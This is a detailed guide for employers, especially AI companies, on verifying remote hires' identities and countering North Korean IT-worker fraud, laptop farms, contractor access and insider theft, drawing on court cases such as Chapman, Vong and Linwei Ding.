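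Most American identity documents contain no fingerprint to compare with, so fingerprints alone don't prove that a driving licence belongs to the candidate. They may reveal a criminal record under another name if the employer has legal access to a suitable database. Otherwise, they are useful only if the company takes them again later and compares the two sets.

NIST requires the applicant to stay in view throughout a supervised video check and the organisation to guard against altered video. This makes the check more reliable than an ordinary interview in which the candidate briefly holds up a card. It suits a low-risk job when the candidate can't travel, and it can also serve as a first check before an in-person appointment.

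### Official advice and company practice

In January 2025, the FBI advised employers to do as much hiring and onboarding as possible in person, and to verify remote workers' identities during interviews, at onboarding and throughout their employment. The fingerprinting and drug tests in its July notice are specific ways to follow this advice. The law firm Morgan Lewis gives similar advice in *Managing Insider Threats and Fake Remote Worker Risks* (2026), and suggests that employers who can't meet someone during hiring could do so after the person starts work.

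Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, has particularly strict rules, which its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, described in a 2025 episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint, *Coinbase CEO Brian Armstrong on bitcoin going to $1 million*. All new employees must come to the United States for orientation, according to APH Networks' *To Avoid Hiring North Koreans, Coinbase Now Requires In-Person Orientations*. The edited interview in ChainCatcher's *CEO Discusses the Behind-the-Scenes Story of Founding Coinbase* (2026) links the trip to sensitive access, so it is unclear whether employees without such access must travel too.

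Coinbase also takes fingerprints, and gives access to sensitive systems only to US citizens with family in the country. Armstrong said he didn't want people in these jobs to think they could flee and avoid extradition. The citizenship rule is therefore meant largely as a deterrent and does little to verify identity.

BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, described the changes as monumental for a company that had long focused on remote work. An engineer in Brazil might now need a visa to attend orientation, and could not get sensitive access without American citizenship. It is a separate question whether other employers could lawfully copy the citizenship rule. The example shows that a large technology company was willing to impose such rules, but it doesn't show how well they work, because Armstrong didn't say how many impostors they had stopped.

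No leading AI company appears to have published a comparable rule. Trust Swiftly's *Why do leading AI labs use IAL3 identity proofing* claims that AI companies increasingly ask for IAL3 checks on their staff and suppliers. This is weak evidence, because Trust Swiftly sells these checks and doesn't name any of the companies.

### Stand-ins with genuine passports

In the governments' July 2026 alert, IC3 asks online job platforms to consider requiring in-person interviews, but also warns of stand-ins who meet employers in person. Both points are reasonable, because an in-person meeting stops an impostor who has nobody to send, but not one who has a willing facilitator.

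According to the Justice Department, three Americans lent their identities to IT workers abroad between 2019 and 2022, and two of them, Alexander Travis and Jason Salazar, went to drug tests in the workers' place. The scheme ended almost three years before the FBI advised employers to require drug tests. Travis, who was serving in the US Army, received at least $51,397 for his part, and Salazar at least $4,500. A court later sentenced Travis to 12 months in prison. Sjouwerman wrote in October 2024 that he knew of people who had got around drug tests and requirements to collect equipment at an office.

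The case of Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong shows what one identity check can miss. Vong worked in a nail salon and had no degree or experience in software. Gerut (2025) reports in *Nail salon employee pleads guilty after holding 13 remote IT jobs* that Vong met a man calling himself William James through a mobile phone game. Vong reportedly told the FBI that James had said he could legally earn money by getting programming jobs and handing over his login details.

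In early 2023, somebody using Vong's name had an online interview with a senior developer at a Virginia company, and the developer took a screenshot. The real Vong then attended the final interview with the chief executive, also online, and held up his driving licence and passport. The company took another screenshot. Investigators believe the first screenshot shows a North Korean worker and the second shows Vong.

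The company hired Vong to work on a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contract for software that government agencies use to manage sensitive national defence information. The job required US citizenship, which he had. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*, the FAA authorised him to receive an identity card for access to government buildings and systems. James did the work from China, and someone using Vong's name attended the daily video meetings.

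The company dismissed Vong after it applied for a security clearance for him and learned that he might have another job. The chief executive showed Vong's picture to the senior developer only after the dismissal, and the developer said that this was not the man he had interviewed or worked with. The company had both screenshots before it shipped the laptop and could have compared them in about a minute.

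Vong admitted that at least 13 companies hired him between 2021 and 2024. They paid more than $970,000 in all, and a judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Wire Fraud*.

Checking Vong's passport in an office would not have exposed him, because the passport was genuine and belonged to him. He could have passed an IAL3 session too. He was an American citizen whom the authorities could easily prosecute, so he might even have passed Coinbase's checks unless somebody at the orientation had asked him to write code. If he believed the arrangement was legal, the threat of prosecution would not have deterred him. An employer can at least warn every new hire in writing that they could go to prison for letting somebody else do the job under their name.

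In-person checks are still useful. The PurpleDelta operators invented personas with AI-generated faces, so they would have needed a local person with matching documents for each appointment. Facilitators cost money, can make mistakes and can give evidence to the police. The suspected deepfake applicant in Japan gave up when the employer asked to meet, but nobody has published how many impostors do.

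### Connecting the verified face to the work

Using a stand-in becomes much harder if the employer records the face it verified and compares it with the faces of the people it deals with before and after the check.

The checker should make the first comparison at the appointment, comparing the person in the room with both the passport and saved images from every interview. This would have exposed Vong if he had come to an office, because his face matched the passport but not the developer's screenshot.

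The checker then photographs the candidate, with consent, and the company stores the picture where the future manager can't replace it. For sensitive roles, the company can also keep a fingerprint or a face template (a numerical description of a face that software can compare). It has to protect these records and decide in advance when to delete them, since nobody can change their fingerprints after a leak.

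Next, the company ties the verified person to a login device, commonly a security key, which is a small piece of hardware the employee needs to log in. Under IAL3, the organisation has to issue or register the first device on site. If it does this at a later session, it must take a new biometric sample and compare it with the one from the proofing session. A key with a fingerprint reader is harder to pass on than one that needs only a PIN, because the owner can send someone the PIN in a message.

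But a facilitator who runs a laptop farm could keep the key at home next to the company laptop, press his finger on it each morning, and let the worker abroad take control of the computer. The login then proves that the verified person was near the laptop, but not that he is typing. The company has to look for remote-control software separately and keep checking who does the work.

Someone from the security team can video-call the new employee on the first working day and compare their face with the stored photograph. This would catch a developer who takes over the job and shows his own face. A facilitator who knows about the call can attend it, so later checks should be unannounced. The caller should also ask about recent work, which someone like Vong would have found hard to explain even when his face matched.

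As an invented example, suppose that a facilitator looks after several laptops and can get to the right one in time for 70% of unannounced calls. If the calls are independent, he has about a 76% chance of missing at least one of four. An honest employee who answers 95% of calls has about a 19% chance of doing the same. A missed call is therefore a good reason to call again or arrange a visit, but not to dismiss somebody. A facilitator who looks after only one laptop and never leaves home might answer every call.

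An impostor could also use face-swapping software to look like the facilitator on these calls, so some of the later checks should happen in person, for instance when the team meets once or twice a year. Morgan Lewis lists repeated absence from in-person meetings and company events as a warning sign. Some people miss them because they are ill or have small children, so the company should offer these employees an appointment near home before drawing any conclusion.

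These measures work best together. The comparison with the interview images catches a facilitator who appears only for the identity check. The unannounced calls are meant to catch one who also does the interviews. None of these measures would catch a competent programmer who interviews under his own name, attends every meeting and shares his work with a foreign state.

### When to verify

An employer can verify identity before it makes an offer, or after the offer but before it gives the new hire access to anything.

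Suppose a company fills 100 remote jobs and has four finalists for each. If it verifies all the finalists in person, it needs 400 appointments. If it verifies only the people who accept an offer, it needs about 100. If two of those people are impostors, the company has to reopen two searches or call the runners-up. Verifying every finalist would therefore take about 300 extra appointments to avoid two failed offers. Most of the people making the extra trips would be honest candidates who don't get the job.

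Checking identity in person after the offer, but before giving the new hire a laptop, account or key, protects the company's systems nearly as well as checking earlier, because an impostor without access can't copy anything. He may have learned a little about the company from his interviews, but he would have learned most of that before an earlier check too. The offer should state that it depends on the in-person check, and the company should arrange the check quickly so that a genuine candidate doesn't resign from another job and then have to wait.

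The employer can announce the in-person identity check in the job advert, even if the appointment comes last in the hiring process. This takes almost no effort and may discourage impostors who have nobody to send to the appointment. It also lets candidates who have difficulty travelling ask early about an agent near their home.

The main danger of checking later is that companies will make exceptions. For example, a manager whose project is behind schedule might ask IT to open an account for a new engineer who can't travel for another month. If a company lets 10% of new hires start before their appointment, that group could include far more than 10% of the impostors, because impostors have the strongest reason to ask for a delay.

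It is safer to build the rule into the account system, so that IT can't create a login until the checker has recorded a successful appointment. If an exception is unavoidable, someone outside the hiring team should approve it, and the new hire should get only training material until the appointment takes place.

The timing of the check matters less for the most sensitive jobs. Engineers who handle model weights would work on company premises anyway, so a final interview at the office adds little inconvenience and also tests their skill. On the same visit, the company can check their documents and compare their faces with images from the earlier interviews. It can compare them again when it issues the security key. For a website developer who will always work from home, a visit to a nearby agent after the offer is usually enough if the agent has the interview images.

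## Shipping the laptop and opening access

An impostor can interview and program from abroad, but he needs someone in the country where he claims to live to receive the laptop, keep it running and let him control it remotely. In a blog post quoted in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026), CrowdStrike writes that laptop farms solve physical, financial and legal problems that these workers can't easily overcome from outside the country.

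Checking the delivery address is therefore useful, because the employer decides where the parcel goes. If the impostor has stolen an identity and the employer ships the laptop to the victim's home, the victim receives a computer he didn't ask for and the fraud probably ends there. The check is weaker when a forged document already shows the laptop farm's address. It fails when a facilitator lends out his own name, because he will keep the laptop at his real address.

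### Christina Chapman's laptop farm

*US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme* (Apostol, 2025) dates Chapman's scheme from October 2020 to October 2023. She helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies under 68 stolen identities, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). The employers included a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer, a major television network and a Silicon Valley technology company. The workers kept a list of vacancies at companies they particularly wanted to join. They also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, mostly without success.

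Chapman received the companies' laptops at her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. She kept many of them there, with notes recording the company and identity associated with each. She sent another 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including several shipments to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She also received wages in her bank accounts, forged payroll cheques in the stolen names, and passed the proceeds on to people overseas. American tax records attributed much of the income to the people whose identities had been stolen.

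Investigators searched the house in October 2023 and seized more than 90 laptops. Chapman pleaded guilty in February 2025, and in July a judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. The judge also ordered her to forfeit about $284,556 that she was due to pay the North Koreans and to pay a further $176,850, the amount she had charged them for her help, according to Fortune (2025). Her fees came to about 1% of the more than $17 million the scheme brought in.

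Each company knew only that it had sent a laptop to an address in Arizona, and couldn't see the other companies' laptops in Chapman's house. But the 68 people whose names the workers used can't all have lived there, so an employer that compared the delivery address with a genuine record of the person's home would often have found a mismatch.

The workers' other helpers have gone to prison too. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, received 60 months for selling them stolen identities, which they used at 40 American companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. In April 2026, Kejia Wang received 108 months and Zhenxing Wang 92 months for a scheme that placed workers at more than 100 companies and earned North Korea over $5 million. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology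 Worker Scheme* describes Kejia Wang as the scheme's American manager. He supervised at least five facilitators, who kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. One of the scheme's workers stole data covered by military export controls from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

### The Texas raids

In September 2026, the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and KVM devices. A KVM device lets someone operate a computer's keyboard, screen and mouse from elsewhere. North Texas e-News' *Operation Lonestar Roundup dismantles North Korean IT worker network* (2026) quotes the FBI's Dallas chief saying that each laptop "potentially represents one company". Many employers could therefore be involved, although not all 187 devices were laptops.

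That is an average of fewer than five devices per home, compared with Chapman's 90 or more. If small farms are becoming typical, an employer or courier will have more trouble spotting one by the number of parcels it receives. Some of the farms may still be large. At the press conference, the US attorney spoke of people with 30 to 50 laptops in the family room.

By mid-October, authorities had announced no arrests from the Texas searches. They had arrested two men in an Ohio case involving about 70 companies and $3 million, which some reports confuse with the Texas raids. Greig (2026) writes in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* that the Justice Department did not answer when asked whether the Ohio case was linked to the Texas searches.

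Prosecutions probably make facilitators harder to recruit, but employers can't rely on them to end the problem. The FBI says the workers deliberately approach Americans who are short of money. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that CrowdStrike was still identifying an average of two new cases a day in September.

### Where the parcel may go

In July 2025, the FBI advised employers to send equipment only to the address on the employee's identity documents. If the employee asks for a different address, the employer should require further documents to verify it. The employer should also withhold access to every system until the background check is complete. In an earlier notice, the FBI also advised employers to watch for changes of address between hiring and delivery.

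HR should copy the laptop's shipping address from the document the identity checker inspected, not from an email the new hire sends after accepting the job. Confirming that somebody lives at the address isn't enough. According to Help Net Security, the FBI said in October 2026 that most of the names and addresses the workers give employers belong to other people.

*Hidden in Plain Sight*, a law firm's guide for employers (Welling, Shaheen and colleagues, 2026), recommends requiring photo identification on delivery, or having the new hire collect the laptop in person with a member of the team. The employer should also ask the carrier to refuse any request to redirect the parcel. CrowdStrike found that workers had claimed they were moving at the last minute in order to divert laptops already on their way, according to ITPro's *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea*.

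The same rule should apply to replacement laptops. ITPro reports that workers have also filed false police reports of stolen laptops to get employers to send new ones to a laptop farm. A police report proves only that someone reported a theft. When a staffing firm supplies the worker, the company that owns the laptop should control the delivery itself, because workers have used such firms to redirect clients' laptops without the firms noticing.

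For sensitive roles, the new hire should collect the laptop in person. The colleague who hands it over should compare the person with both the identity card and the photograph from the identity check. Paid helpers complete fingerprinting and drug tests, the FBI's Dallas chief said in FOX 4's *FBI raids Texas 'laptop farms' helping North Korea fund nuclear weapons*. A helper with a good forged card might fool a courier, but to fool the colleague he would also have to look like the person in the stored photograph.

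A facilitator who passed the identity check himself can collect the laptop, take it home and connect it for somebody abroad, so the employer still has to monitor activity on the laptop once it is in use.

### Employees who have just moved

Many honest people will fail a strict address rule. Some have moved since they got their driving licence. Others live with a partner whose name is on all the bills, and many passports show no address.

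Suppose a company hires 200 remote workers in a year. Twenty have recently moved, two are impostors, and all 22 ask for delivery to an address that isn't on their documents. Only about 9% of these requests come from impostors, and treating them all as fraud would wrong 20 people. But approving every request that comes with a plausible story would send laptops to both impostors.

Asking for a tenancy agreement or an electricity bill helps, and is the kind of further proof the FBI means. But a facilitator who lives at the address can produce real bills or write a tenancy agreement for an imaginary lodger. It is safer to hand over the laptop in a way that doesn't depend on the address. The employee can collect it from an office, a colleague nearby or the agent who checked their identity, and the company can pay for the trip. This also suits people who have no settled home.

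For the few employees who can't travel, the company could send the laptop to the new address and have them unpack it on a video call, read out the serial number and show their face to somebody who can compare it with the stored photograph. This is a weaker check than meeting them, so they should have access only to email and training material until somebody from the company has met them in person.

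The exception should have a time limit, such as 60 days to update the licence or meet a colleague. Somebody outside the hiring team should approve it and write down the reason. If the employee asks for another change of address before the laptop arrives, the company should hold the parcel and arrange for them to collect it in person. If the employee provides a police report for a missing laptop, the company should lock that laptop remotely and hand over the replacement in person. An honest victim of theft then has to make a trip, but the company doesn't accuse them of anything.

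### What the employer can see once the laptop is on

Before shipping the laptop, the employer can make it harder to give someone else control of it. The FBI's January 2025 notice recommends disabling local administrator accounts and limiting who can install remote desktop programs. An employee's attempt to install one will then fail and can alert the security team.

The table lists signs based mostly on official warnings, along with honest explanations that an investigator should consider first.

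| Sign | Possible fraud | Possible honest reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved remote-control software | Somebody elsewhere operates the laptop | A relative helped to fix a fault | Block it and ask who connected |
| Unfamiliar hardware attached | A KVM device for remote control | A switch for sharing one keyboard between two computers | Ask to see the desk on a video call |
| Logins from several countries within hours | Several people use the account | Travel, or a VPN that hides the user's location | Ask about it and end unexplained sessions |
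| Logins that last day and night | A team works in shifts | A long-running program | Compare the hours with the work done |
| Several employees on one home connection | A laptop farm | A couple or flatmates | Compare delivery addresses and identity records |

A laptop in a laptop farm will pass a location check. The check is more useful for finding laptops that have been sent abroad, as 49 of the devices in Chapman's case were. Typing delay can help identify a remote operator when the laptop's location looks right, and it led Amazon to its impostor, but a slow home connection also causes delay.

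Nisos saw inside a farm through the laptop it sent to Jo, the applicant who had confirmed an invented hurricane. Jo asked for delivery to an address that was not on his résumé and had no connection to the real Floridian whose identity he was using. The laptop's camera showed what looked like a closet full of devices. Nisos counted about 40 devices on the network and identified 20 as part of the farm. The workers controlled the laptops through KVM devices, which Nisos warns are hard for corporate security systems to detect because they work even before the laptop's operating system starts.

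An employer that searches only for forbidden programs could therefore miss the arrangement. It should also check what is plugged into the laptop and who is sitting in front of it. Nisos could film the closet because it was investigating a suspected fraudster. An ordinary employer shouldn't secretly switch on cameras in its employees' homes, but it can ask everybody to join some video meetings from the company laptop. If an employee always joins from another device, the laptop may be somewhere else, and a colleague can ask them to switch.

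### The honeypot company

*Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* describes Ballena Azul, a fake cryptocurrency start-up that Eldritch and García invented to attract North Korean workers. García posed as its team lead and was in touch with a recruiter for the workers, who proposed a developer named Angelo. Angelo recommended Jack, and Jack recommended Lucas. The researchers hired all three.

The researchers then asked for identity documents. Angelo said he lived in Texas but sent a California driving licence, and data in the image file showed that somebody had edited it with Google's Gemini. Lucas sent a licence in another person's name. Only Jack's licence matched the name and place he had given. A company that compared the documents with the employees' claims would have stopped two of the three before shipping anything. The men may have been unusually careless because they thought that the team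 lead was on their side and that the founders hired on trust. A fourth candidate refused to show photo identification for at least a month, until he had received his first salary, and the researchers did not hire him.

The researchers gave the men virtual desktops, which are computers that run on a company's servers and appear in a window on the employee's own machine. The desktops recorded everything the men did on them. On the first day, the men looked up the machines' specifications and checked where they appeared to be located. Angelo installed a remote desktop program and signed in to his own Google account, which gave the researchers access to his browsing history and saved passwords. The men also shared login codes with one another through a website. A physical security key would have prevented this code sharing, because it doesn't produce a code to share.

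Many honest developers look up a new machine's specifications, so this is weak evidence. Installing remote-control software on the first day is much more suspicious, especially if the company has forbidden it. The researchers knew whom they were watching and had no comparison group of ordinary employees, so their recordings don't show how often these signs would raise false alarms. ANY.RUN, which published the account, also sells the recording system.

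Both investigations traced connections to Astrill, a VPN service. Eldritch and García recommend blocking it, which takes little effort, but Nisos notes that Astrill is popular in China, so an honest employee travelling there might also use it.

Virtual desktops would help an AI company keep its code off home laptops and record how people use the code. But an employee who connects from his own computer doesn't need anyone to receive a laptop for him, so the company loses the check that delivery provides. It can restore that check by allowing connections only from a company laptop that the employee has collected in person.

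### An AI engineer's first 90 days

Phased access gives a new employee system rights in steps, each after a further check. The table shows how this could work for a training-infrastructure engineer, who belongs in the strictest vetting tier because the job can give access to model weights. The timing is a judgement, since nobody seems to have published a comparison of different schedules.

| Earliest day | What opens | Check that opens it |
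|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email, chat and training material | Identity verified in person, background check complete, face matches on a video call |
| 8 | One code repository and made-up test data | Laptop shows no unexplained remote control, and the engineer can explain a first exercise |
| 31 | Other code the project needs, with a colleague approving every change | Unannounced video call from the company laptop, with questions about recent work |
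| 61 | Unreleased models, with their safety filters on | Review of foreign contacts and second jobs complete |
| 91 | Training clusters, and weights if the job needs them, on company premises | Full vetting complete, new face or fingerprint comparison on site, security team reviews the logs |

The number of days listed for each stage is a minimum. An impostor who wants a salary is happy to wait 90 days because he is paid for all of them, so a stage should never open just because the date has arrived. The clusters stay closed until the full vetting is finished, even if that takes five months.

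The early stages limit what a thief can take before anybody notices him. According to the FBI's January 2025 notice, North Korean workers have copied company code repositories to their own profiles and cloud accounts. The FBI acknowledges that developers often copy repositories, so a company can't treat every copy as theft. Instead, it can give a new engineer only the repository he needs, and investigate if he copies far more than his task requires or sends code to an account the company doesn't own.

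The same limits should apply to any AI agent the engineer uses, or he could skip the later checks.

Phasing in access makes new engineers less useful at first. The company can reduce the delay by starting the full vetting when the candidate accepts the offer, while they are still working out their notice elsewhere. If fixing an urgent fault requires the new engineer's knowledge before day 91, a colleague who already has access can type while the engineer advises. This avoids granting emergency permissions that people might forget to remove.

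### Checking identity again

Identity checks should continue after the first 90 days, and Eldritch and García advise mostly remote companies to do some of them in person. Checking most staff once a year and people with access to training systems twice a year, for example, is easy to administer, but an impostor who knows the date of a check can prepare for it.

Some checks should therefore follow events that put equipment, money or access into new hands, such as a request for a replacement laptop, a new address, a move to a more sensitive job or a new bank account. The FBI's July 2025 notice advises watching employees who change bank accounts often, because banks close accounts they find suspicious. One change is ordinary, so a short video call is enough, but several changes in a few months justify a meeting in person.

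A company that introduces these rules also has to check the people it hired before them. It should start with those who have the most access and check everyone in that group, including the managers. An impostor who joined three years ago may have more access than any new hire, and nobody will have compared his face with his passport.

A warning may also come from outside the company. The FBI tells people who receive a tax form for a job they never held to contact the business that issued it. Payroll staff should pass such a call to the security team straight away, because the caller may be the person whose name an employee is using.

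### When an employee turns out to be an impostor

Suspicions should go first to a small group from security, HR and legal. Welling and colleagues advise this group to rely on facts it can state, such as mismatched documents or unexplained remote access, and to write down the reasons for each step. If the evidence is ambiguous and the employee has little access, the company can reduce that access and ask the employee to meet somebody within a few days. An honest employee can usually clear up the matter at that meeting. If an unknown person is controlling a laptop that can reach training systems, the company should cut off access immediately and ask questions afterwards.

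The group should preserve evidence before it alerts the suspect, as long as this doesn't leave valuable systems open. The company can quickly save its own records, including access logs, chat messages, interview recordings, payment details and delivery addresses. The laptop is harder to secure because it is in somebody else's house. A facilitator could destroy the evidence on it by reinstalling the operating system, as a PurpleDelta operator once suggested. The security team should copy what it needs from the laptop remotely, then isolate the laptop from the network without wiping it.

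The company then has to shut off all of the impostor's access at the same time, including cloud accounts, access keys for programs, AI agents and any accounts he holds with contractors. If it disables email in the morning and the code repositories in the afternoon, he has several hours' warning. The FBI warns that workers may steal session cookies, small files that keep a user logged in, and continue from another device, so the company has to end all open sessions as well as change his password. It also has to replace any shared passwords or keys he could have read.

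The company can then work out what he took. Investigators should look for copied repositories, large downloads and transfers to private cloud storage. An AI company should also check whether he opened saved copies of model weights and what he asked unreleased models. Logs may not show everything he took, because he could have filmed his screen without downloading anything. Another engineer should review the code he changed, since he may have left himself a way back in. If he altered training code or data, the company needs to find out which models used them.

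The investigation should extend to the people who recommended him and those he recommended. At Ballena Azul, hiring one worker led the researchers to hire two more. Eldritch and García warn that several operatives in one company could influence its code reviews and approvals. Two could defeat a rule requiring two people to approve every operation on the weights. The company should also search its records for other employees who share his delivery address, bank account or home internet connection.

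A dismissed worker may try to extort the company. Some workers have published stolen code, according to the FBI's January 2025 notice, and Help Net Security reports that the FBI's October 2026 notice mentions death threats against former managers and their families. The company should decide in advance who, other than the manager who dismissed him, will answer his messages. It should keep every message, report threats of violence to the police and offer the manager protection.

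Welling and colleagues warn that a worker may present extortion as a claim for severance pay. A lawyer should approve any payment, including final wages, because paying a North Korean worker can break sanctions law. Paying a ransom also gives the company little protection, because the worker can keep a copy of whatever he took, including model weights.

American companies should report the case quickly to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and can also contact their local FBI office. Companies elsewhere should report it to their national police or cybersecurity agency. Reporting is worthwhile even if the impostor took nothing, because the address where he received his laptop may hold other companies' machines. Nisos found about 20 laptops in one laptop farm.

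He may also apply again under a new name. Welling and colleagues expect former workers to do this, using their knowledge of how the company hires and résumés tailored to its vacancies. Recruiters should check new applications against his old phone numbers, addresses, bank details and portfolio, starting with applications for the job he has just left.

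## Contractors and genuine employees whom hiring checks miss

Staffing firms, data-labelling companies and outside testers choose their own workers, and an AI company may know little more than the names of those who use its systems. Hiring checks also do little about employees who applied honestly under their real names and later decided to steal.

### Workers from a supplier

The FBI says North Korean IT workers commonly find jobs through contract work. It warns that outsourcing IT work can make a company more vulnerable because the supplier does the hiring. The impostor Amazon found was a contractor, and Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong's employer in Virginia was a supplier to the Federal Aviation Administration.

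The FBI suggests that clients "seek to educate" their suppliers about its guidance. But a supplier that earns a fee for every worker it places has a reason to skip checks that slow it down. The client can make the checks binding by writing them into the contract.

The supplier should verify each worker's identity to the standard the client uses for its own staff in the same access tier. It should also send the client the record of each check, including the photograph and the checker's name, so that the client doesn't have to rely on the supplier's word.

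The contract should name each worker, and each should have a separate account. If six people share one login, nobody can tell which of them copied a file or whether a seventh person has started using it.

The supplier should need the client's written approval to replace a worker or subcontract the job, and any replacement should pass the same checks before logging in. Suppliers often swap workers for ordinary reasons, such as illness or a more urgent project, so a new voice on a call may not surprise anyone. That makes it easier for one person to do the interviews and another to do the work.

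The client also needs a right to audit, so that it can inspect identity records, payment accounts and login histories before it suspects anybody. If two of the 40 workers a supplier provides are impostors, a client that picks ten files at random has only about a 44% chance of picking at least one impostor's file, and that file may look perfect. With so few workers, the client may as well check all 40 files and speak to each worker.

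A contract lets the client claim damages, but that won't recover stolen model weights, and a dishonest supplier will sign terms it doesn't intend to keep. According to the FBI, facilitators have set up American front businesses, including some that claim to offer short-term technical contractors. The client should therefore investigate an unfamiliar supplier before vetting its workers. It should find out who owns the supplier, visit its office and contact previous clients whom the supplier didn't suggest.

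For sensitive work, the client or an agent it chooses should also meet each worker. The client should then issue equipment and grant access in the same steps as for a new employee. For low-risk work, the supplier's records and a few unannounced calls are probably enough.

### Access to Mythos Preview through a contractor

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected testers because of its hacking abilities. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The users reportedly got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloomberg's source was one person familiar with the matter, who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The person said the group had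 used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and, according to The Next Web, had no evidence at the time that the activity had spread beyond the supplier or affected its own core systems. Fortune (2026) also carried the story, but all three outlets relied on Bloomberg for how the group got in, so their agreement adds little evidence. It is unclear what the investigation concluded or whether the contractor's employee knowingly helped. None of the three reported a theft of model weights or a false identity.

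If Bloomberg's account is right, checking the employee's passport would have made no difference. A login that works only with a physical key and a company-managed laptop would have been harder to share. Anthropic could also have looked for one account in use from several places.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He wrote software that helped GPUs, a type of chip widely used to train AI models, run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him access to confidential information about how those data centres worked.

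The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes how he uploaded such information to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. He copied text into a notes program on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files covered Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its GPU systems, a custom network card and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer, and the charges concerned this infrastructure rather than model weights.

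News reports give different totals for the material involved because prosecutors changed their figures. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) gave a total of more than 500 files, and the 2025 version gave more than 1,000. At trial, the government referred to more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets.

Less than a month after the uploads began, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent nearly five months in China from October 2022 and attended meetings with Rongshu's investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. According to a document he circulated that November, Zhisuan had experience with Google's computing platform and would "just need to replicate and upgrade it". He never told Google about either company.

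On 2 December 2023, while he was in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier files. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

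Around 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then suspended his access, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, the first of which had gone unnoticed for about 19 months.

Google's investigators also watched footage from the entrance to Ding's building and saw another employee, whom Mint describes as an intern, scan his badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when Ding was in China. The employee said Ding had asked for this to make it look as if he was working from the office. Google had a system that alerted its security team when somebody's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. The false scans should have triggered an alert if Ding logged in from China, but prosecutors mention no such alert in their account of how Google found him.

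### The verdict and the sentence

Most of these details are allegations from the indictment. A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, but the verdict doesn't confirm every detail, such as the story about the badge. His lawyers had argued that prosecutors had no evidence he meant to use the documents for his start-up or the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

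The judge, Vince Chhabria, later agreed with part of this. In August he left the theft convictions in place but acquitted Ding of espionage. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Gekker and colleagues, who cited the case to argue for deeper vetting, described it as theft to benefit China, but the part of the conviction about benefiting China no longer stands.

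On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports an additional fine of $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. The maximum prison term for a single count of trade-secret theft is ten years.

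The outcome could still change. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Which safeguards would have stopped Ding

The answers in this table are judgements based on the public record of the case.

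| Safeguard | Would it have stopped him? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Document, record and reference checks | No | He used his own name and apparently had a genuine career |
| Video interview and questions about location | No | He was the engineer he claimed to be |
| Identity check in person | No | The person at the check would also have done the work |
| Control over laptop delivery | No | The laptop went to the right person |
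| Access in steps over 90 days | No | The uploads began three years after he joined |
| Clearance-style investigation in 2019 | Probably not | The first known offer from a Chinese start-up came in 2022 |
| Regular review of second jobs and foreign contacts | Possibly | He would have had to disclose his other jobs or lie |
| Unannounced meetings in person | Possibly, but late | They could have exposed the false badge scans, but he had already copied the files |

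The regular review is the most promising of these. The draft SL5 standard sets a 13-month review cycle for the most sensitive jobs, which would have put at least one review between Rongshu's offer and Ding's resignation. But a questionnaire relies on honest answers, and Ding had already signed an employment agreement that barred conflicting work. The reviewer would also have needed to look for outside evidence. Rongshu's head told potential investors in April 2023 that Ding was its chief technology officer, though a reviewer in California might not have learned this.

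### Other accusations against genuine staff

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of an American intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors in AI models, briefly lists similar cases. In 2019, former Tesla engineers were accused of taking the source code of its driver-assistance system to a new job at a Chinese company. Yahoo sued an engineer for allegedly stealing hundreds of thousands of pages of source code. The report doesn't give the outcome of either case.

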